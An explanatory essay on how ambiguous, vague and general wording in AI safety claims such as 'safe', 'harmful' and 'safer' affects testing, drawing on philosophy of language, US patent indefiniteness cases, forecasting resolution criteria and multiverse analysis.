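# Ambiguous and Vague Safety Claims: When a Claim Must Be Given One Reading Before It Is Tested

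## What makes a claim ambiguous, vague or general

A safety claim is a published statement of how a system's risk, capability or safeguard compares with some standard, such as "this model is safe to release" or "our filters stop harmful requests". Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish them when they release a new model, and regulators, customers and outside researchers want to know whether the claims are true. To find out, a tester needs the claim's testable content, meaning the possible observations that the claim rules out or makes less likely. Everyday words such as "safe" and "harmful" often leave this content unspecified.

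An ambiguous claim has two or more meanings. It has no single verdict until someone chooses one, because the same evidence can support the claim on one reading and refute it on another. A vague claim has one meaning without a sharp boundary, so tests can settle the clear cases but no amount of testing will settle the borderline ones. In casual speech, people use "ambiguous" and "vague" almost interchangeably for anything unclear. A tester who calls a claim "vague" may therefore want to know what the speaker meant or where the speaker would draw the line, and these two problems have different remedies.

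### Ambiguity, vagueness, generality and context

"Bat" is ambiguous: it can mean a flying mammal or a club for hitting balls, and a speaker can say which they mean. "Bald" is vague because there are borderline cases, heads to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Aunt" is general. It has one meaning, a parent's sister, and covers both sides of the family without specifying either. Adam Sennet uses all three words in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), and also describes context dependence, which people easily mistake for ambiguity. The word "I" is context dependent because it has one meaning but refers to a different person when a different person speaks.

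Ambiguity can come from the structure of a phrase or sentence as well as from a single word. A "superfluous hair remover" may be a remover of superfluous hair or a hair remover that is superfluous. The sentence "every AI model fails on some prompt", where a prompt is the text that a user enters, may mean that each model fails on at least one prompt, possibly a different one for each, or that there is a single prompt on which all models fail. A security team would react differently to these two claims.

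Many words have more than one of these properties. Roy Sorensen's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, is "child", which can mean either someone's offspring of any age or a young person. The second meaning is vague, because childhood has no clear last day, and the word is also general, because it covers both boys and girls. On Sorensen's account, a word is ambiguous because it has several meanings, but it is vague only through a particular meaning that is vague. So it makes little sense to look for borderline cases of "child" before choosing a meaning. In Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness*, ambiguity is uncertainty about how one level of representation maps onto another (for example, how a string of words maps onto structures or meanings), while vagueness is uncertainty about what a particular term means.

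Someone who switches between two meanings of a term during an argument commits equivocation. Sorensen gives the example of arguing that children ought not to work, that everybody is somebody's child, and that therefore nobody ought to work. Both premises are plausible only if "child" means something different in each.

Discovering that a word is general or vague also weakens a speaker's evidence for a claim, while discovering that it has a second meaning does not. A man who says "all bachelors are men" and then learns that "bachelor" can also mean a male seal has no reason to take anything back, because he was not talking about seals. A girl in South Africa who says that no elephant can be domesticated, and then learns that Asia has another species, has good reason to be less sure, because her general word included animals she had not considered. Learning that a case is borderline has the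 same effect, since Sorensen holds that anyone who concedes this has conceded that he does not know whether the word applies.

### Borderline cases and the sorites paradox

In 1902, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined "vague" for a dictionary of philosophy. By his definition, a proposition is vague if there are possible situations for which it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had he thought of them, would have regarded the proposition as excluding or allowing them. The uncertainty is intrinsic when it exists because the speaker's own habits of language don't settle the question, not because the listener is ignorant of something. Agler argues in *Peirce and the specification of borderline vagueness* that Peirce was the first to distinguish vagueness from generality and mere lack of detail, ahead of Bertrand Russell. The definition is useful here because it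 concerns what a proposition excludes, which bears directly on the proposition's testable content.

Many cases look borderline only because of the method used to examine them. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index and check whether it exceeds 30. If he is still hard to classify, she can consult charts that relate weight to height. Sorensen calls a case a relative borderline case if it resists one method of inquiry and an absolute borderline case if it would resist every possible method. His example of an absolute case is a two-headed man who loses one head, because no further fact about the man would reveal whether he has been decapitated. Peirce's definition is about absolute cases.

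The two kinds of borderline case are easy to confuse. "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" has an answer, where the rib cage ends, though it sounds like a question without one. Someone who declares a question indeterminate too soon gives up an inquiry that would have succeeded. This is a real risk with AI systems, because a cheap test often leaves a result unclear when a more expensive one might settle it. For example, a questionnaire may not show clearly whether a model gives dangerous help to an untrained chemist, while a laboratory trial may. That would be a relative borderline case, and the remedy is a better experiment.

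Absolute borderline cases produce a famous puzzle, the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Sorensen runs it on "child":

1. A one-day-old human being is a child.
2. If a human being is a child at the age of *n* days, then that human being is also a child at the age of *n* + 1 days.
3. Therefore a human being 36,500 days old is a child.

A person who is 36,500 days old is about a hundred years old and is not a child. Step 1 is clearly true, and the reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction, so step 2 seems to be at fault. But in classical logic, if step 2 is false, there is some number *n* such that a human being is a child on day *n* and is no longer one on day *n* + 1. Most people find that unbelievable. Some philosophers accept the sharp boundary and say we cannot know where it is, while others would rather revise logic.

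The same argument works on "safe". If a model that complies with none of 10,000 dangerous requests is safe, and one extra compliance never turns a safe model into an unsafe one, then a model that complies with all 10,000 is safe. Adding a "borderline" category between safe and unsafe helps less than it seems to. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, and it is no clearer when twilight begins than when night does. Sorensen takes this as a sign that "borderline" has borderline cases of its own, although some philosophers reject the idea.

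### What a speaker can settle by saying so

Suppose a speaker says "no child should work" and a listener objects that everybody is somebody's child. The speaker can reply that he meant young people. English already contains that meaning, and he has only told the listener which one he was using. Now suppose the listener asks about a seventeen-year-old apprentice. Sorensen argues that the speaker has no such discretion here. He cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that is not one of the word's existing meanings. He can stipulate that meaning, but then he is using the word in a special way for a special purpose, and he has introduced a cut-off, a boundary set to classify the borderline cases.

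A cut-off of this kind is a choice about how to use the word, not a discovery about what it already meant. Sorensen would judge it by its simplicity, how much of the clear usage it preserves and how fruitful it proves. The best cut-off may even reclassify some cases that used to be clear. A speaker who admits to departing from ordinary usage no longer has to show that "child" always meant "under eighteen", though others may still think the cut-off is a poor one.

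Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro, however, hold that speakers do have this discretion, so one competent speaker can apply a word to a borderline case and another can decline to without either making a mistake. Sorensen replies that a professor who writes "judgment" does not waver on hearing that "judgement" is also acceptable. If classifying borderline cases were optional in the same way, we should not waver on learning that a case is borderline, but in fact we hedge or withdraw. Sorensen's reply describes well what speakers do, but it does not settle whether they are right to do it.

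Suppose a developer calls a model safe and later explains that "safe" meant an attack success rate below 1%. That rate is the share of harmful goals that testers got the model to fulfil, according to the judges who graded the attempts. The developer has set a cut-off rather than clarified a meaning, because no meaning of the English word "safe" contains the figure 1%. The same issue arises in court, where a judge must often rule on a borderline case. *May Judges Sometimes Lie?* (2007) reports that Sorensen equates such rulings with lying. Even someone who disagrees with him can want the decision to be labelled as a decision.

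### Tests for ambiguity

Listing different situations that would make a sentence true does not show that the sentence is ambiguous. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" can be true whether she is older or younger than me, and whether she took office last week or ten years ago, but it is not ambiguous on either point. "They saw her duck" is ambiguous, because "duck" can mean a bird or a movement. The standard collection of tests for telling such sentences apart is *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, a 1973 working paper by the linguists Zwicky and Sadock that became a book chapter in 1975.

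The contradiction test checks whether a speaker can affirm and deny the same word of something without contradiction. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" is odd but consistent, because "dog" can mean a canine or a male canine. "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction. Sennet applies the same test to "that bank isn't a bank", which a speaker can make consistent by pointing at a river, and to "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt", which remains a contradiction even if the speaker specifies the father's side of the family.

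The conjunction test uses a word once but applies it in two senses. Colours can be light and feathers can be light, but "the colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a pun. Zwicky and Sadock count the available understandings. "Morton tossed down his lunch" may mean that he ate it quickly or that he threw it to the ground. If "tossed down" had one unspecific meaning, "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" should have four understandings, including the two in which one man eats and the other throws. Those mixed understandings are missing, except as a joke, so the phrase is ambiguous.

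The definition test, which goes back to Aristotle, counts a word as ambiguous only if no single definition covers all its uses. "Uncle" is not ambiguous by this test, because "brother of someone who has a child" covers every uncle. "Financial institution or riverside" covers every bank, but only by joining two definitions with "or", so the test depends on how strict we are about what counts as a definition.

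All three tests can mislead. The hardest cases for Zwicky and Sadock are words with both a general meaning and a narrower one within it, such as "dog", which can mean any canine or only a male. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" should lack the mixed understandings, in which one person saw a male and the other a canine of unspecified sex. But any situation that fits a mixed understanding also fits the one in which "dog" means any canine both times, so no example can show that the mixed ones are missing. Sarcasm causes a different problem. In "Grobman is a real genius, and so is Chomsky", a hearer who takes the praise of Chomsky as sincere must take the praise of Grobman as sincere too. Applied mechanically, the test would make "genius" ambiguous between "very clever" and "very stupid", and metaphors would make almost every sentence endlessly ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock attribute these results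 to speakers not meaning literally what they say.

Words with closely related meanings are more contentious. They also matter more here, because nobody is likely to confuse the "safe" in "a safe model" with the kind that holds money. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" is a good sentence, even though the thing on the shelf is a physical copy and the bestseller is an abstract text. Several philosophers have concluded that the conjunction test fails for such words. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, reply that this conclusion is too quick, because on some theories "book" has a single meaning throughout that sentence. They accept, however, that a good conjunction shows at most that the word has one meaning in that sentence, and that it may have others elsewhere. A bad conjunction is evidence that a word has several meanings, but further facts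 can overturn that evidence. For example, "*War and Peace* is well-written, as is my last e-mail" is bad only because the two things are so unlike.

### Is "harmful" ambiguous?

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), a paper on large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, gives "harmful" as an example of a word with several discrete meanings, including physical, emotional and reputational harm. It adds, rightly it seems, that choosing one of these meanings still leaves vagueness, because there is often no definite answer to whether a particular case counts as emotional harm. The paper then uses "ambiguity" to cover both multiple meanings and vagueness. This suits its purpose, which is to defend leaving contested terms open, but it does not suit someone testing a claim.

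The tests suggest that "harmful" does not have discrete meanings. "The fall harmed him, and so did the rumour" is not a pun, although a fall injures the body and a rumour the reputation. "The rumour was harmful, but it wasn't harmful; it ruined his name and left his body alone" sounds much more like the sentence about the aunt than the one about the bank. It is also easy to give the word a single definition, "tending to leave someone worse off". Being able to say "physically harmful" and "emotionally harmful" does not show that the word is ambiguous, and Zwicky and Sadock warn against this kind of argument. We can also say "a white sweater" and "a coloured sweater", but "she wore a sweater" is not ambiguous between them.

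So physical, emotional and reputational harm look like kinds of harm under one general meaning, though this is not certain. A reporter may write that a fire ruined a family firm but that nobody was harmed, and there "harmed" seems to mean "physically injured". Either the word has a narrow meaning inside the general one, like "dog", or the context of a fire report narrows the topic. The conjunction test cannot settle which explanation is right. By Liebesman and Magidor's reasoning, the good conjunction does establish that at least one meaning of "harm" covers both falls and rumours.

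Whether a word is ambiguous or general can determine whether a counterexample refutes a claim. Suppose a developer states that a model produces no harmful output, and a critic finds that it invents criminal records for real people. If "harmful" is ambiguous, the developer can answer that the statement concerned only physical harm, so the critic has refuted a claim nobody made. If "harmful" is general, the statement denied every kind of harm, and the critic has refuted it. The developer can still narrow the claim to physical harm, but that is a new and weaker claim. Saul Kripke, whom Sennet quotes, thought philosophers were much too quick to appeal to ambiguity and advised, "Do not posit an ambiguity unless you are really forced to".

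### What "safe" leaves unstated

"Safe" is more plausibly ambiguous than "harmful", though safety claims seldom depend on the difference between its two meanings. A safe person is out of danger, while a safe toy puts nobody in danger. Aristotle noticed the same pattern in "healthy", which applies first to people and then, by extension, to whatever preserves or produces health in them. In AI, something can be safe in one sense but not the other. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. "The weights are safe, but they aren't safe" makes sense if no thief can reach them but any thief who did could do great damage. Someone could also equivocate by arguing that anything safe may go on the internet, that the weights are safe because they are behind three locks, and that the weights may therefore go on the internet.

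Even if "safe" means "puts nobody in danger", a claim that a model is safe leaves open the hazard, the people and the use. The hazard could be a criminal's misuse, an honest user's mistake or the model's own unprompted actions. The person at risk could be an adult novelist or a lonely thirteen-year-old boy. The model could be used as a chatbot or given control over a company's servers. These do not seem to be further meanings of the word. "The bridge and the medicine are both safe" is not a pun, even though bridges and medicines are used differently. One definition covers all these cases: a thing is safe for certain people, in a certain use and against a certain hazard, if the chance that it will harm them in that way is low enough.

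"Safe" depends on context, as "tall" does, rather than being general, as "aunt" is. "I visited my aunt" is true whichever side of the family she is on. If "the model is safe" worked like that, it would be true as long as the model was safe for somebody in some use, and every model would qualify, because any model is safe enough while it is switched off. If it meant safe for everybody in every use, nothing would qualify. Speakers mean something in between, and the context has to supply it, just as it supplies whether "tall" means tall for a philosopher or tall for a jockey. "Tall" partly passes the tests for ambiguity. Sennet finds that "that man is tall but he's not tall" can escape contradiction if the speaker stresses the second "tall" strongly enough, and the same seems to be true of "safe".

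In conversation, people usually use context to fill in what a claim leaves out, without noticing that they do. A published safety claim reaches parents, regulators and security engineers, who do not share a context. For a tester, each way of filling in the people, the use and the hazard therefore acts as a separate reading, although no dictionary lists these readings as it lists the meanings of "bat". The claim cannot be judged true or false until somebody chooses a reading, and the developer can say which one was intended.

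The words "low enough" may stay vague even after every blank has an entry, just as "tall for a jockey" still has borderline cases. How vague they are can depend on the use. Graff (2000), in *Shifting Sands*, observes that the form of the phrase "are enough grains of coffee for Smith's purposes" does not settle whether it gives rise to a sorites paradox. No single grain makes the difference if Smith wants a decent cup of coffee, but the 500th does if he has bet that he can produce exactly 500 grains. Few uses of an AI model set an exact threshold as Smith's bet does, and where the use sets none, a developer who puts a number on "low enough" has chosen a cut-off.

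## The case for choosing one reading before any test

When a safety claim has more than one reading, the strictest response is to refuse to test it until somebody has chosen one. The argument for refusing has four steps:

1. A test result supports or undermines a proposition, which is what a sentence means on a given reading.
2. An ambiguous sentence expresses different propositions on different readings.
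3. The same result can support one of these propositions and undermine another.
4. So the result gives the sentence no verdict until somebody chooses a reading.

The first step separates words from what people mean by them. Words can be ambiguous, but a proposition presumably cannot be, as Sennet observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because it is already a meaning. The third step requires only that results *can* differ between readings, and often they don't. A claim that passes on every reading is true whatever the speaker meant, so some people would rather check all the readings than choose one.

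### Two readings of "safer"

Take the claim "model B is safer than model A". It may mean that B gives fewer harmful answers per request, or that B gives fewer harmful answers in total. Suppose the two models have the following record over one month:

| Model | Requests | Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| B | 5,000,000 | 1% | 50,000 |

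The claim is true per request, since B gives half as many harmful answers as A, but false in total, since B gives two and a half times as many. Two evaluators who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about the claim, and collecting more data will not resolve the disagreement. At these rates, B would be safer on both readings only if people sent it fewer than 2 million requests.

Each reading has plenty of testable content, since one rules out B having the higher rate and the other rules out B having the higher total. Someone who does not know which reading the speaker meant can be sure only that the claim rules out B having both the higher rate and the higher total. That is much less than either reading rules out, and for some ambiguous claims the readings rule out nothing in common. It is therefore only a slight exaggeration to say that an ambiguous claim lacks testable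 content until somebody chooses a reading.

Vagueness is less of a problem than ambiguity. Suppose everyone agrees to count harmful answers per request, but "harmful" has borderline cases, which make up another 0.3% of each model's answers. Even if we count all of B's borderline answers as harmful and none of A's, B's rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%, while A's stays at 2%. B is therefore safer wherever we draw the line for harm. The borderline answers could change this result only if they made up at least 1% of B's answers.

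A general claim is even easier to refute, because one counterexample of any kind it covers is enough. If "harmful" is general, a single libel or poison recipe refutes the claim that a model never gives harmful answers.

### One result, two likelihood ratios

Few tests prove or refute a claim, so it helps to measure how strongly a result favours the claim. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 9 to 1 turns even odds into a 90% probability, and a ratio of 1 to 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

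"The weights are safe" can mean that nobody can steal a model's weights, or that a thief could do no great damage with them. Suppose the developer hires hackers, who spend a month trying to steal the weights and fail. Suppose also that such a team would fail 90% of the time if the defences were good and 10% of the time if they were bad. The failure then favours the claim by 9 to 1 on the first reading. It is no evidence either way on the second, provided the developer guards dangerous and harmless weights equally well, because the team is then as likely to fail against one as the other. Someone who gave each reading a 50% chance of being true should now be 90% confident that nobody can steal the weights, and still 50% confident that a thief could do no great damage with them.

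A listener who thinks the two readings equally likely could average these figures and conclude that the developer's statement is 70% likely to be true. That calculation is legitimate, so the listener can still learn something from the test despite the ambiguity. But 70% is the wrong figure for anyone with a decision to make. An insurer pricing the risk of theft should use 90%, and an official worried about what a thief could do should use 50%. Even if more hackers proved that theft was impossible, the average would rise only to 75%, because their work has no bearing on the second reading.

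### Equivocation

Ambiguity can also spoil an argument whose premises have each passed a test. Sorensen gives a simple example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: no child should work, everybody is somebody's child, so no one should work. If "child" means a young person throughout, the argument is valid, but the second premise is false because most people are not young. If "child" means offspring of any age, the argument is still valid and the second premise is true, but the first premise now bans work for everybody's sons and daughters, including fifty-year-olds. No single reading makes both premises acceptable, and if the meaning changes between them, the conclusion no longer follows.

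The figures for models A and B allow an argument with the same fault:

1. If model B is safer than model A, then replacing A with B will reduce the number of harmful answers that people receive.
2. Model B is safer than model A.
3. Therefore replacing A with B will reduce the number of harmful answers that people receive.

If "safer" means fewer harmful answers in total, the first premise is true and the second is false. If it means fewer harmful answers per request, the second premise is true, but the first is false when B attracts five times as many requests as A did. A developer who acted on this argument would then increase harmful answers from 20,000 to 50,000 a month.

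In practice, one person seldom makes the whole argument. An engineer measures the rate per request and writes in a report that B is safer. A press officer copies the sentence into an announcement. An official who cares about the total reads the announcement and approves the replacement. None of them has used "safer" in two senses, so none of them notices the equivocation, and the official can cite a sound test to support the second premise. If the engineer had written "per request", the official could have seen that the premise did not fit the decision. Such a repair is always possible because, as Sorensen points out, speakers of any natural language can specify whichever reading they want.

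### Frege and Popper

The demand for one meaning per term owes much to the German logician Gottlob Frege. He wanted to be able to check an argument by its form alone, which is impossible if a word can change its meaning from one line to the next. Yet in 1892, as Sennet quotes him, he tolerated variations in an expression's sense as long as it still referred to the same thing, though he wanted them kept out of a demonstrative science and a perfect language. By that standard, an ambiguity does no harm in conversation if every reading picks out the same thing. "Safer" fails even this lenient standard, because one reading picks out B and the other picks out A.

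The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that every genuine scientific theory rules out certain events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Albert Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, which physicists of the time thought very improbable, and Arthur Eddington's observations in 1919 could have refuted the theory. Popper thought that no conceivable human behaviour could refute psychoanalysis, and he concluded that clinical observations did not really support it either. He held that real support comes only from attempts at refutation, for which "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

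Popper's requirement that a theory be falsifiable applies directly to ambiguous claims, although ambiguity was not his complaint about psychoanalysis and he had little patience with philosophers who worried about language. A developer who says "B is safer than A" without choosing a reading can point to the rate when the rate falls and to the total when the total falls. Each reading could fail a test, but the developer can keep defending the sentence unless both fail. Popper said the Marxists of his day had similarly protected a testable theory by adding hypotheses whenever its predictions failed. Changing the reading after a failure has the same effect and is harder to notice, because the words stay the same.

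Choosing one reading gives evaluators a shared question, but they still need judgement to answer it. Evaluators who have agreed to measure harmful answers per request must still agree on whether a particular answer was harmful. Popper accepted that every test stops at some statement that researchers agree to accept, and he compared their agreement to a jury's verdict.

### Patent claims

American courts enforce a similar rule for patents. The numbered "claims" at the end of a patent set the boundary of its owner's temporary monopoly. Competitors have to work out from the claims which products they may not make, much as a tester has to work out which observations a safety claim rules out. *Exercising a Duty of Clarity* (Boothe, 2015) describes an 1822 case in which the Supreme Court asked how anybody could avoid infringing a patent without being able to find out what it covered.

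For some years from 2001, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, applied the rule leniently. It rejected a claim as indefinite only if the claim was "insolubly ambiguous". A claim survived if judges could work out a meaning for it, even if this was hard and reasonable people would disagree about the result. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nautilus, Inc. v. Biosig Instruments, Inc.* (2014) addressed whether this standard was good enough when a claim had, in the words of the petition, ["multiple reasonable interpretations"].

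Biosig's patent covered a heart-rate monitor for exercise machines. The monitor was a bar with two electrodes for each hand, mounted "in spaced relationship with each other". Biosig took the phrase to mean the distance between the two electrodes. Nautilus, which sold exercise machines, argued that the distance had to be greater than the width of each electrode. The trial judge found that the phrase did not specify what the distance should be. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the distance could not be greater than the width of a hand or so small that the two electrodes became one.

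The Supreme Court unanimously replaced the lenient standard. People skilled in the field must now be able to understand a claim's scope "with reasonable certainty" when they read it with the rest of the patent and the record of its examination. A judge's ability to find some meaning in the claim years later is not enough. The justices noted that applicants have strong incentives to write ambiguous claims, and that the person drafting a claim is best placed to remove the ambiguity. They sent Biosig's claim back to the Federal Circuit, which upheld it under the new standard.

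The effect of the change is clearest in a dispute over plastics. Dow Chemical had patented a plastic whose "slope of strain hardening coefficient" was at least 1.3. Strain hardening is what happens when a material becomes harder as it stretches, and the slope comes from a graph of force against stretch. That part of the graph is usually a curve, so its slope varies from point to point. Judge Dyk (2015), in *The Dow Chemical Company v. NOVA Chemicals Corporation*, counted three established ways of finding the maximum slope:

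- draw a line from the breaking point back to the point at 90% of the total stretch
- take the slope just before the break
- pick two points on the straightest part of the curve

Dow's expert used a fourth method of his own, fitting lines to groups of fifty data points and keeping the steepest. The methods could give different slopes, so the choice of method could decide whether a rival's plastic infringed the patent. In 2012 the Federal Circuit upheld these claims, holding that they were not invalid merely because the slope could be measured in several ways. In 2015, after *Nautilus*, the court found the same claims indefinite because a skilled reader could not tell from the patent which method to use.

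Dow's figure of 1.3 was precise, but its claim failed because nobody could tell what the number measured. A developer who promises a harmful-answer rate "below 1%" can have the same problem. The Federal Circuit (2015) reached a similar result in *Teva v. Sandoz*, where a drug patent specified a "molecular weight" without saying which of three standard measures it meant. In a mixture with equal numbers of molecules weighing 10 and 30 units, the average weight is 20 if every molecule counts equally and 25 if each counts in proportion to its weight.

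Courts are often more forgiving of vagueness. The justices in *Nautilus* cited with approval a 1923 decision on a patent for a paper-making machine that placed a wire at a "substantial elevation". The phrase has borderline cases, but a skilled papermaker could easily have found a height that worked. But Boothe reports that even under the lenient standard, the Federal Circuit rejected a claim that depended on whether a computer screen was "aesthetically pleasing", because the patent offered no objective way to judge.

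### Forecasting questions

People who run forecasting competitions face the same problem before the event instead of after it. They ask for the probability that something will happen by a certain date, and later score the answers. To make scoring possible, they publish each question with resolution criteria that specify what will count as a "yes", which source they will use to decide, and when they will decide.

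Suppose the organisers leave these out and ask, "Will model B be safer than model A next year?" Ann takes this to be about harmful answers per request and says 95%. Ben takes it to be about the total number of harmful answers and says 20%. At the end of the year, B has the lower rate and the higher total. The organisers go by the total, so the answer is "no". A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Ben's penalty is 0.04 and Ann's is about 0.90, close to the maximum of 1, even though both of them expected B to have the lower rate and the higher total.

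Decision analysts catch such questions in advance by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but will not interpret a question or exercise judgement. A question is well posed if she could answer it without asking what it means. Otherwise, the organisers should rewrite it. Even if she listed every harmful answer that A and B will ever give, she could not say whether B will be safer until somebody told her how to count them.

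The clairvoyant test requires more than the argument for choosing a reading does. Suppose "B will be safe" means that B will seldom harm its users. The clairvoyant may know the exact rate of harm and still find the claim borderline, because "seldom" has no cut-off. A forecasting competition needs a "yes" or "no" for every possible outcome, so its resolution criteria have to supply cut-offs as well as readings. A tester who can accept "borderline" as a result doesn't need a cut-off.

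### When context chooses the reading

One objection is that people often understand ambiguous sentences without stopping to choose a reading. Sennet notes that an ambiguous sentence need not leave any doubt about what the speaker meant, and gives the example of hearing that someone is in a car accident every ten seconds. Listeners don't take this to mean the same person each time. If testers demanded clarification of every sentence with two possible meanings, they would get little testing done.

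The objection is right about most sentences, but it does not weaken the argument. A test result can support or count against a claim only under a particular reading, whether the speaker states that reading or the context makes it obvious. An engineer who points to a chart of harmful answers per thousand requests and says "B is safer" has chosen a reading, and a colleague would not need to ask which one. Patent judges rely on context too. *Nautilus* requires them to read a claim alongside the rest of the patent, and RPX's *Courts Analyzing Indefiniteness Must Look Beyond Claims for Answers to Unanswered Questions* describes a later ruling that faulted a judge for considering the claim's language "standing alone". Biosig's "spaced relationship" survived because the surrounding documents and a skilled reader's knowledge made its scope clear enough.

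Context works well when the audience shares a purpose and the other readings would be absurd or useless for that purpose, but it works badly when one sentence reaches audiences with different purposes. "I ordered filet mignon", another of Sennet's examples, does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked. A diner and a butcher's customer would both find the sentence clear, but the diner would complain if the meat came raw, while the customer would expect it raw.

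"B is safer than A" can fail in this way. A shopkeeper choosing a chatbot for her website wants to know how likely the next answer is to be harmful, so she takes the claim to be about the rate. A health official planning for the number of people who will receive bad medical advice takes it to be about the total. Both are careful, but neither notices that the claim has a second reading, so neither asks which one is meant. A developer can check for this quickly by asking a few people from each audience, separately, what measurement would prove the claim wrong. If they name different measurements, the context does not make clear which reading is meant.

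Patent law reduces this problem by having judges ask what a claim would have meant to a single audience, people skilled in the field at the time of the application. Dow still lost, because skilled readers had three established methods to choose from. Developers publish safety claims for everyone, so they have less help from context than Dow had and more reason to add "per request".

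## The case for testing every reading

A tester who does not know which reading a speaker meant can list every reading that the speaker may have intended or that a reasonable listener might take, and test each one separately. Someone has to choose between the readings only if the results differ and a decision depends on the difference. Supporters of this approach agree that a result bears on a claim only under a particular reading, but they deny that people must settle on one reading before testing starts.

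Sometimes we can tell whether an ambiguous claim is true without settling what it means, because every reading gives the same answer. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis mentioned the sentence "Fred went to the bank". If Fred went to a riverside branch of the First National, the sentence is true whichever kind of bank the speaker meant. If he went nowhere, it is false either way.

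### Three outcomes

The example is again "model B is safer than model A." Model A's record is the same as before, and the table shows three possible months for B. The third is the one already described.

| B's month | Rate, against A's 2% | Total, against A's 20,000 | What a tester may assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million requests, 1% harmful | Lower | Lower (15,000) | "B is safer than A" |
| 1 million requests, 3% harmful | Higher | Higher (30,000) | "B is not safer than A" |
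| 5 million requests, 1% harmful | Lower | Higher (50,000) | "B is safer per request but not in total" |

In the first month the claim passes on both readings, so the tester can repeat the developer's sentence without qualification, and listeners will believe something true whichever way they understand it. But the tester should not add anything that is true on only one reading. For example, "B is twice as safe" would be wrong about the total, which is only a quarter lower than A's.

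In the second month the claim fails on both readings, so the tester can deny it outright. A developer who says critics have misunderstood it would have to offer a third reading.

In the third month, the claim is true on one reading and false on the other, so the tester can't affirm or deny it without saying which reading is meant. Even then, choosing one reading may be unnecessary. An official who will approve B only if both the rate and the total fall can reject it without choosing. A hospital that will send the same 10,000 requests to either model can also avoid choosing, because a lower rate will also give it a lower total. A health official who cares about the national total does need to choose, and her purpose determines which reading to use.

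### Why labels matter in an argument

Lewis held that, strictly speaking, only the readings of an ambiguous sentence are true or false, not the sentence itself. If each reading is either true or false, the same three outcomes follow: the sentence is true on every reading, false on every reading, or true on some and false on others. Lewis wanted to know how to reason with sentences of the third kind.

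Suppose that a model's weights are "safe" in the sense that nobody can steal them, but not in the sense that a thief could do no damage with them. Suppose also that no thief has a copy. Now consider this argument:

1. Either the weights are safe or thieves have a copy.
2. The weights are not safe.
3. Therefore thieves have a copy.

The first premise is true if "safe" means that nobody can steal the weights, and the second is true if "safe" means that a thief could do no damage. Each premise is therefore true on some reading, but the conclusion has only one reading, and it is false. If "safe" keeps one meaning throughout, one of the premises is false.

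Classical logic guarantees that a valid argument with true premises has a true conclusion, provided that each ambiguous word keeps the same meaning throughout. But Lewis pointed out that this guarantee is little use to someone who knows only that each premise is true on some reading, because she cannot tell whether any single reading makes them all true. She also cannot assume that speakers keep to one meaning, since they often switch within a sentence. In Lewis's example, "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank", the first "bank" is probably a riverside and the second a financial institution.

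One remedy is to remove all ambiguity before reasoning. Lewis imagined a pessimist who objects that this is impossible because we have no unambiguous language in which to explain the ambiguous one. The pessimist would prefer a weaker logic that does not allow the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". A tester would find it hard to work without this step, because she uses it whenever she rules out one of two possible explanations of a result and accepts the other.

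Lewis replied that we usually need less than the pessimist demands. For reasoning with "and", "or" and "not", it is enough if every sentence in the argument is either true on all its readings or false on all of them. For instance, if "the weights are safe" were false on both readings, the first premise could be true only if thieves had a copy, and the conclusion would follow. Lewis had no firm view on whether we can always meet this condition.

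His reply supports the rule about what to assert after each outcome. If a claim passes on every reading, we can use it in later arguments as it stands, even though it is still ambiguous. If it passes on only some readings, it needs a label such as "per request" wherever we use it, or somebody may combine it with a premise that is true only on another reading. Philosophers called supervaluationists apply a similar rule to vague words, and count a sentence as true if it is true wherever we set the word's boundary.

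### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Some scientists already do something close to this with their data. Before analysing a survey, they must decide whom to exclude, how to group the answers and so on, and several options are often reasonable. Steegen et al. (2016) proposed running the analysis on every reasonable combination of these choices, which they call a multiverse analysis.

Steegen et al. tried this method on two published studies of whether women's religious and political attitudes change with fertility during the menstrual cycle, and whether the change differs between single women and women in relationships. One choice in the analysis arose from an ambiguous answer option on the questionnaire. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which might mean casual dating or a committed relationship. The original researchers counted these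 women as single. Steegen et al. also ran the analysis with them counted as in a relationship, and again with them left out.

The other choices included five ways of dividing a cycle into days of high and low fertility, all from papers by the original lead researcher and her colleagues. For the first study, of 275 women, the choices together gave 180 combinations, or 120 after Steegen et al. removed the inconsistent ones. The original researchers had reported a statistically significant result for religiosity, meaning that a pattern at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result. In the second study, of 502 women, 88 of the 210 analyses were significant.

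For attitudes to social issues, whether the result was significant depended mostly on how the women who chose the ambiguous answer were classified. Nearly all the analyses that counted them as single gave a significant result, and none of those that counted them as in a relationship did.

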